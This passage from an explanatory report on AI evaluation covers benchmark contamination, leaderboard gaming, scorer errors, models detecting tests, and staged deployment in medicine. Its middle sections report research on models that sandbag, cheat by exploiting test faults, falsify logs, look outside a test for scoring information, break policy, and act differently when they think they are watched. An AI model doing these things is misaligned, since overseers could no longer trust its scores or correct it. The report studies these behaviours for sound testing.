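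Later models scored up to 8 points lower on the new exam, GSM1k, than on GSM8k. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dropped little or not at all. Because the drop varied between families, two models a few points apart on GSM8k could swap ranks on GSM1k. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. They could also solve problems they hadn't memorised, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

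The leading models may have done well because their developers kept the old exam out of the training data, or because the models could solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and they thought the company was unlikely to have taken special care with that model alone. If they are right, a model that shows no drop may still have seen the old exam.

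GSM1k was not completely sealed, because the researchers had to send the questions to the companies that ran the commercial models they tested. The researchers thought these companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept a few problems in reserve in case of a leak.

*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a similar experiment on one category of TruthfulQA, an exam about common misconceptions. The new questions had to pass four tests of whether they were hard to tell apart from the old ones before the researchers compared 20 models' scores on the two sets. The researchers also checked three models for word-for-word recall of the original questions, and all three had substantially inflated scores.

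### Leaked cases in newer exams

Much of the recent work concerns SWE-bench, an exam for programming agents. The agent receives a software project and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The faults come from public projects, so the original fix may be in a model's training data.

*BenchChecker* (2026) describes a tool for finding such cases. Removing them lowered the scores of the ten leading entries by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that developers had checked by hand. These are relative drops, so the largest would reduce a score of 70% to about 62%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related exam, the largest drop was 55.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, the drops were below 10% for problems that take a person less than an hour but over 20% for problems that take one to four hours. Contamination therefore inflated scores most on the longer problems,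 which matter most for comparing strong agents.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) finds leaks earlier, in base models, which developers have not yet adapted for particular uses. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced complete questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the models' ranking. A company that builds on a public base model can therefore have a contaminated system even if its own engineers never trained it on the exam.

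In an extreme case, contamination can make a score meaningless. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a deliberately overfitted version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 99.91 out of 100 on a reading test called NarrativeQA. The best ordinary model in the comparison, GPT-4o, scored 80.40.

None of these three studies replaced the leaked questions with new ones, so their corrections are approximate. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, including 20 that leaked. If the examiners give no credit for the leaked questions, the model scores 60%, which assumes that it would have failed all of them without the leak. If they remove those questions instead, it scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, which assumes that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest. Only new questions of the same kind would show which figure is more accurate.

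### Choosing among private variants

Chatbot Arena is an exam with new questions every day. A member of the public types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. Because the questions keep changing, a model cannot do well just by memorising old ones.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found, from records of about 2 million votes on 243 models, that a few companies could still select for luck by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best result. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

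To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. The best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points from luck alone, by the calculation used earlier for 20 versions of a system. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

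The paper's simulation of this practice is less useful. It gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Part of the gain is also real, because the simulated variants differ in true quality. A company that picks the best of 27 variants probably gets one that is both better and luckier than average, and a fresh test of the winner would remove only the part of the gain due to luck.

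LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, told the news site TechCrunch that it does not treat one provider unfairly when another chooses to submit more models. This response addresses the complaint about access but not the statistical problem. Selecting the best of several variants inflates the score even if every provider may submit 27.

Singh and colleagues also directly measured the effect of teaching to the test. Companies with models on the site receive many of the users' questions, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. They trained models on a fixed budget and varied the share of examples that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Training for an exam's style of question can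 thus still raise scores when the questions change.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time.

### Mistakes that freezing preserves

Freezing an exam also freezes its errors. SWE-bench Verified was meant to have few of them, since 93 professionals had screened its 500 problems, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026, examined 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that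 reject correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, so an agent that always wrote correct fixes might still fail up to 16% of the exam. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the exam's problems in training. In July it published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, of SWE-bench Pro, a newer exam with longer tasks.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) gives examples of such faults in SWE-bench Verified. In one problem, the official fix fails the tests. In another, the tests can give different results for the same fix.

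An audit of problems that models fail will mostly find errors that make scores too low. Tests that accept a wrong fix make scores too high, and they appear in problems that models pass. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes two earlier audits of solved problems in the original SWE-bench. The audits found that many of these problems leaked the solution or had tests too weak to tell a correct fix from a wrong one. Removing them cut success rates by more than half.

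Specialists make such mistakes too. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. The update included *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the revised tier, and describes that tier as a different test set. That score is not directly comparable with an older model's score on the original 50 problems. A fair comparison would require running the older model on the new set, or rescoring both models on the problems that did not change.

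A few errors in the answer key could decide whether the refund agent passes. If 10 of the exam's 200 frauds were really honest requests, an agent that judged every request correctly would appear to miss 10 frauds, the most the exam allows. An 11th such error in the key would make it fail. The company should correct the key, but it shouldn't let engineers dispute only the cases their agent got wrong. Reviewers who don't know the agent's answers could instead check a random sample of all the cases. The company could then rescore earlier agents with the corrected key.

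### The harness and the scorer

Even when an exam's cases and answers are perfect, the software around them, called the harness, can determine the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, a difference of 37 percentage points caused by the harness alone. That is about three times the average drop in scores when researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a more extreme example. In the ComtradeBench exam, the supplied harness made all five of the decisions that the audit examined. Seven models from three providers produced identical files, so the exam could not distinguish between them. The study also tested the retail part of tau-bench, a customer-service exam, with four supplied harnesses. Changing the harness changed the ranking of models, and the average score varied by 0.267 on a scale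 from 0 to 1. But each combination of model and harness was tested on only 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, some of which may be due to chance.

The choice of scorer can matter just as much. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 simulated customer conversations in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The agents could change airline and retail records but had to follow a written policy. Im scored every conversation by several methods, including a language-model judge that read the transcript and the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final records with an answer key.

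The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. The benchmark failed 1,007 conversations, and the judge passed 929 of those. The agents' overall pass rate was 53% under the benchmark's scoring and 96% under the judge's. With a pass mark of 90%, the agents would go into service under the judge's scoring but not under the benchmark's.

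To find out which scorer was closer to human judgement, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. The table also includes a rule that checks only whether the agent changed a record when the answer key expected a change.

| Scorer | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Wrong decisions about changing records that it caught, out of 53 |
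|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 40 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 24 |
| Language-model judge | 58% | 6 to 9, depending on its inputs |
| Passing every conversation | 57% | 0 |

The judge was hardly better than a rule that passes every conversation. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The exchange ended politely, and the judge passed it. The labelled sample had 11 forbidden changes of this kind, and the judge passed all of them. A judge using the strongest model in the study still passed six. When Im gave that judge the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

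The simple rule also caught all 11, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The study counted a case among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that was not in the answer key, which is exactly what the rule detects. The rule's result of 24 out of 53 is a fairer measure. The rule also works only if it is specified in advance whether each request should lead to a change, and a live service often won't have that information.

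The human labels are uncertain too. The two labelers were Im and a colleague, and they often disagreed about whether an agent had complied with the policy. On that question, a rule that called every conversation compliant matched the final labels better than any automated scorer did. The agents and the main judge were older models from the GPT-4.1 family, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models.

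Im also tested automatic checks meant to block forbidden changes before the agent altered a record. Without the checks, the agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding the checks did not significantly reduce this rate. In the conversations Im traced, the summary given to the checking model left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the checks rejected valid requests.

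Before the refund company freezes its scorer, it should run the scorer on answers that people have already marked, including some wrong approvals with polite and plausible explanations. It should also count wrong passes and wrong failures separately, because a single agreement figure would not show whether nearly all of the scorer's errors are wrong passes.

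## Experiments on whether models behave in tests as they do in use

Replacing an exam's cases exposes a model that has memorised the old ones, but the model may still recognise the new cases as an exam. Even if nothing has leaked, unusually tidy files or a request to save the answer as "solution.py" may be enough for it to tell. If the model then acts differently than it would in use, even a sealed exam gives a misleading score.

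A test can make a model look better or worse than it is in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose (sandbagging) or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### Three ways to measure awareness

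The simplest method is to ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 finished transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within months.

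The result depends on how researchers ask and which real transcripts they use. Questions chosen for one model underestimated another's ability by up to eight points on the same scale, and models consistently rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A more basic limitation is that the question suggests to the model that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer does not show whether the model recognised the test while doing the original task.

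Researchers can instead read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This shows what a model considered without being asked, but it misses a lot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied both methods to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When asked directly, the model classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of conventional test and 5.4% of real conversations. But in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, its reasoning mentioned such a test in only 1.2% to 26.8% of samples.

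A model's vocabulary can also mislead a reader. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, describes a model that came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work. The researchers found these terms only after extensive manual review.

The third method looks for awareness in the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe, which is a simple detector for a pattern in that activity, as follows:

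1. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
2. They averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two prompts, which gave them a direction.
3. They scored new prompts by how far the activity lay in that direction.

In each of six open models, a probe on the best layer separated real conversations from test questions with a score above 70% on the scale used above. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The probe's score for a question was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test.

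Real conversations and test questions differ in topic and style, so a probe may tell them apart by those differences without detecting anything like a belief by the model that it is being tested.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding the direction to its activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a useful check of this method on a model trained to write type hints, which are optional labels in program code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment made it write fewer hints. But strong steering can do damage, and Heidari and colleagues found that some settings made one model return empty answers. A change in behaviour under steering is therefore better evidence if the model still does its ordinary work normally.

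### What awareness does to conduct

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour in response. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently, so researchers have to measure the effect on behaviour separately.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, edited models' reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, they had trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as lying, secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The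 training also made the models' remarks about being in a test more explicit. When the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, covert actions increased, and when they added them, covert actions decreased. Awareness of being tested therefore affects the models' behaviour and may explain part of the improvement, but the experiment does not show how much of it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya later examined o3's training to find where this awareness came from. During one stretch of training aimed only at ability, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training included no alignment tests, so the model had not learned to recognise them from practice. Even as awareness grew, the rate of misaligned actions stayed about as high or rose in many of the tests.

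They also measured metagaming, their broader term for reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor a task. They compared o3 at the end of that stretch of training with the released version, which had also received safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
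| Underperforming to avoid the consequences of a high score | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

The apparent success in the first row may have come from the model learning to act well for good reasons, or from it learning to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

The effect also differs between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which adding or removing remarks about a test in the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers. But editing the reasoning cannot test for awareness that a model never writes down.

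Some laboratories suppress a model's internal signals of awareness that it is being tested, and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about each model. Li and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's reports, along with independent studies, as evidence that altering these signals changes safety-related behaviour. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, suppression in Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut stated awareness from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If these figures are right, the model showed misaligned behaviour when it was less suspicious that it had not shown in the ordinary test, although some of the increase could be a side effect of the suppression.

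In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that a newer system card measures awareness in more detail but omits its effect on conduct. For Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators with access to internal signals found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the resulting change in conduct. Without those, a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

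Another approach is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this two-day experiment very tentative. It covers one task, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing.

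All these experiments change something about a test. An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen took the more direct approach of comparing a test with real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real programming sessions. Unexpectedly, every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

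Part of the explanation may be that the models misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred the aim, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions, where ignoring a planted warning might be the right answer. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the cases that misled the models may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

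OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A test like this can therefore help a company choose between two models, but a gate with a pass mark also needs the score to be close to the model's actual rate in use. With a pass mark of 80%, a model that respects warnings 85% of the time in use but only 60% in the test would fail.

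### One set of runs, three scores

Awareness also matters in tests of ability, because a model that works out how a test operates may find a way around it. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

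The table shows how the result depends on the way METR counts those runs. The last column applies the same counting methods to an invented exam of 100 tasks, in which a model solves 60 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20.

| How the evaluator counts a cheated run | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval | Score in the invented exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 60% |
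| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 75% |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – | 80% |

People who choose the rule for scoring cheating after seeing these numbers can get almost any decision they want. A developer that has promised to hold back models above 40 hours could release this model by counting cheating as failure, while a salesperson could advertise 270 hours from the same runs. With a pass mark of 70%, the model in the invented exam fails under one rule and passes under the other two.

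Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, although it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures what the model achieves by any means, including some that may exist only because the test is faulty. Leaving out the cheated runs assumes that those tasks were otherwise like the rest. For METR, this exclusion removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

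METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a result of 11.3 hours, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A fixed scoring rule prevents people from choosing the result, but it cannot make the result valid if the model has largely bypassed the exam. The organisation running the test should therefore set a level of cheating above which the result is void. Before the test, it also has to define cheating, decide how to look for it and name somebody to settle doubtful cases, because a more thorough search would change the score even under the same rule. The wording of the task needs to be set in advance too, because METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats.

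METR based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals on other evidence, including benchmark results supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review the report, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.

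Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation looked outside the test for information about the scoring. An organisation therefore has to hide the cases from its engineers before the exam and keep the answer key and scorer out of the candidate's reach during it. If the candidate may have reached the scoring information, the organisation should discard the result, even if the score looks plausible.

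### Realistic cases and replayed conversations

The obvious way to keep models from detecting tests is to make test cases look more like real work. The UK's AI Security Institute used its own staff's programming sessions to check how realistic its tests were. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the task, such as an unusual request, from clues in the environment, such as files that don't fit together. If the same tasks occur in real use, clues in the task matter less, because the model would be just as likely to mistake real use for a test. Clues in the environment need fixing because they exist only in the test.

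To look for environment clues, the refund company could run 200 retired fraud cases through the exam harness, then mix the same cases, with new dates, into the stream of requests that its agent sees in shadow mode. Suppose the agent misses 12 frauds in the live stream that it caught in the exam, and misses two in the exam that it caught in the live stream. If the setting made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the company would have good reason to distrust the exam's miss rate.

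Realistic tests also have to cover whole conversations. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's recommendation that one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, which can expose failures that a single question would miss.

Realistic tests remove the obvious clues that a model is being tested, but developers have to keep updating them. OpenAI warns that newer models may easily recognise environments that seemed real to older models. Developers also cannot be sure that a test seems real, because a model may stop mentioning tests but still recognise them. Some clues may be unavoidable, since a test of how a model handles rare opportunities to misbehave has to contain far more of them than ordinary work does.

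Developers can replay real conversations instead of inventing test cases. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, take conversations from an existing model, remove everything after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model with fixed instructions counts several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so the developers can see how well the replays predicted its misbehaviour in use.

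Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. All three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, far closer than in conventional tests. Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the release. On average, these forecasts were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates had barely changed.

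A single large forecasting error could still let a model pass a gate it should fail. The forecast for one behaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. With a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed the gate and then shown the behaviour at more than three times the limit. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live system.

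Replay is harder for agents, because the new model may use tools in ways that the old one did not. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original session, a copy of the code and past tool responses. A model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. When the imitating model lacked the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. OpenAI still warns that inconsistent responses can reveal the simulation.

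Replay also cannot show failures that the old conversations do not provoke, such as misuse of a tool the old model lacked. Very rare failures are as hard to catch by replay as in any other exam. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

### Internal evidence and limited real use

Evidence from a model's internal activity helps when the model recognises a test without mentioning it. If the model's behaviour stays the same after developers suppress the signals that it is aware of being tested, they have some reason to trust the original score. But they may not suppress those signals completely, and they cannot suppress any they have not found. The refund company could not run this check on a commercial model because it has no access to the model's internal activity. It would have to rely on the supplier's results, which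 may concern different tasks.

Limited real use provides evidence that simulations cannot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first gave to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved monitoring before restoring limited access.

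This approach does not need to imitate real work, but the failures it finds happen in actual use, so somebody must be able to stop or reverse them. It can also miss failures that are too rare to occur during the period or that the monitors overlook. Models may also suspect a test during real work, as they did in up to 23.5% of the real sessions in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise the related concern that a model may behave well only where it believes somebody is monitoring it.

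Restricted authority also limits what the company can observe. In shadow mode, the refund agent may detect that its approvals never lead to payments, and in escalate-only mode it approves nothing. Neither mode shows how the agent will behave once it can pay customers, so the company should audit the first $50 approvals as a new test.

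## Field evidence from medicine, driving and software

The refund company is imaginary, but hospitals, transport regulators and programmers have given real automated systems authority in stages, and one regulator withdrew it after an accident. Their experience also shows how carefully people check what a system passes to them. Most of the designs above assume that people check it carefully.

### Silent trials in hospitals

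Doctors usually call shadow mode a "silent trial", "shadow trial" or "silent evaluation". According to *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), a hospital can use one to measure accuracy on its own patients, choose the score at which the system raises a flag, and see whether it fits the staff's routine. If the outcome that matters takes years to appear, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier, correlated outcome.

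*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that did well offline but failed completely on live patients. The team, based in Toronto, had trained it to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients without showing them to the treating doctors.

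| Test | Kidney scans | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, on a random fifth of the old data | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same scans, after repairs | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, with a retrained model | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The live model flagged every kidney, so a hospital that counted only missed obstructions would have found no errors.

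The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the old data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the old images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUROC rose to 0.84 without the extra patient information. The offline exam could not have revealed this fault, because the team had drawn the exam's images at random from files in the same format as the training data.

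After studying the first trial's cases, the team treated them as development data and retrained the model on them. It then correctly ran a second silent trial on new patients. The result is still less certain than 711 scans might suggest, because the 75 scans of obstructed kidneys came from only 28 children, and scans of the same child are not independent. Even no misses in 28 independent cases would have shown only that the model's miss rate was below about 10%. Kwong and colleagues also report that the model caught every obstruction in girls, but that result is based on only six scans.

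Because doctors don't see the predictions in a silent trial, the predictions also can't influence the outcomes used to grade them. In this trial, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. Once surgeons see the predictions, a wrong one could lead to an unnecessary operation and then count as correct.

### Software that may only add scrutiny

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category for radiological triage software, which closely resembles escalate-only mode. The software analyses scans and alerts a specialist to those that look urgent, such as ones showing a suspected stroke. Under the FDA's definition, the software may not remove a scan from the reading list, and the usual reading remains the default for every patient. The FDA created the category in 2018, when it authorised the first such product.

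Moving a scan up the list delays the scans it passes. Suppose ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. If the software moves the last scan to the front, that scan is read 54 minutes sooner, and the other nine patients each wait six minutes longer. The delay is worthwhile if the flagged scan shows a stroke. But if the software raises five false alarms and misses a real stroke, the stroke patient may wait half an hour longer than without the software. A hospital should therefore measure the delay to urgent scans the software did not flag, as well as the time saved on those it did.

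Two Swedish studies tested similar arrangements in breast screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists then met to discuss any mammogram with a risk score above a threshold fixed in advance, even if neither reader had flagged it. The study found that this worked better than ordinary double reading.

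ScreenTrustMRI went further, because its AI could recall women whose mammograms had already been declared clear. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how women with a negative mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9% were invited to take part, then randomly assigned to an extra MRI scan or to none. The scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, which is a high yield, although more than nine in ten women scanned had no cancer detected. The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers over 27 months, which measures benefit better than the number of cancers detected.

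### Letting AI remove a reader

An AI system that only adds scrutiny cannot relieve a staff shortage. European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists. The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could safely select which mammograms needed only one reader.

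The researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two readers examined each mammogram that scored 10, and one reader examined each of the rest. The readers could use the software's findings. The AI had more authority than an escalate-only system because it could remove one of the two readings, but less than an autonomous system because it could not clear a woman without a radiologist.

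*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the trial's interim analysis covered 80,033 women and checked that detection had not fallen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, interim | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women called back, interim | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives, interim | 1.5% | 1.5% |
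| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, roughly the amount expected if nearly nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of two.

Even if single reading finds more cancers overall, it may miss some that a second reader would have caught. Screening offers an unusually good way to check this, because many missed cancers grow until doctors diagnose them before the woman's next screening. These are called interval cancers. In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed this comparison to test whether the rate was unacceptably higher. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported reading did not miss many more cancers, but only weak evidence that it missed fewer.

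The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence in this section for letting a system reduce human checking. It was randomised, had a comparison group throughout, and followed up the cases that the AI group had cleared. But it tested two changes at once, removing second readers and giving the remaining readers AI support, so the support may have made up for some harm from single reading. A third group with two readers and AI support for every mammogram would have separated the effects.

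The refund company has no equivalent of interval cancers, because a fraudster whose claim succeeded has no reason to tell anyone. The company would have to rely on random audits.

### Updates and reused test data

MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening records. Version 2.1 gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 1.7 gave it to 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers with only one reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. The two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers, 44.5% and 45.0%. The trial's results do not automatically apply to the newer version, even though it looks like an improvement, because it changes which women get a second reader.

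Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, explains how each will be developed and tested, sets the pass marks, and assesses the benefits and risks. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The plan works as a frozen exam because the tests and pass marks are set before the new version exists. It covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw, and any others need the ordinary review.

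A manufacturer that updates often will want to test each version on the same scans. In its guidance on software that helps radiologists detect disease, issued in 2012 and updated in 2022, the FDA recommends precautions for reusing test data:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time.
- Retire cases from equipment or procedures that hospitals no longer use.
- Set a small, fixed limit on the number of times each case may be used.
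- Keep the cases away from the people who develop the algorithm, and give them only summary results.
- Log every use of the data, with the person, the test conditions and the result.

These are close to the rules that the theory of adaptive testing implies for a sealed exam. But the guidance is not legally binding, and it lets the manufacturer set the "small" limit, which would have to be calculated from the number of cases and the harm that passing a bad version would do.

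### California's driving permits

California legally requires staged authority for self-driving cars. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules that allow heavy self-driving trucks in the state for the first time (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the mileage for each step.

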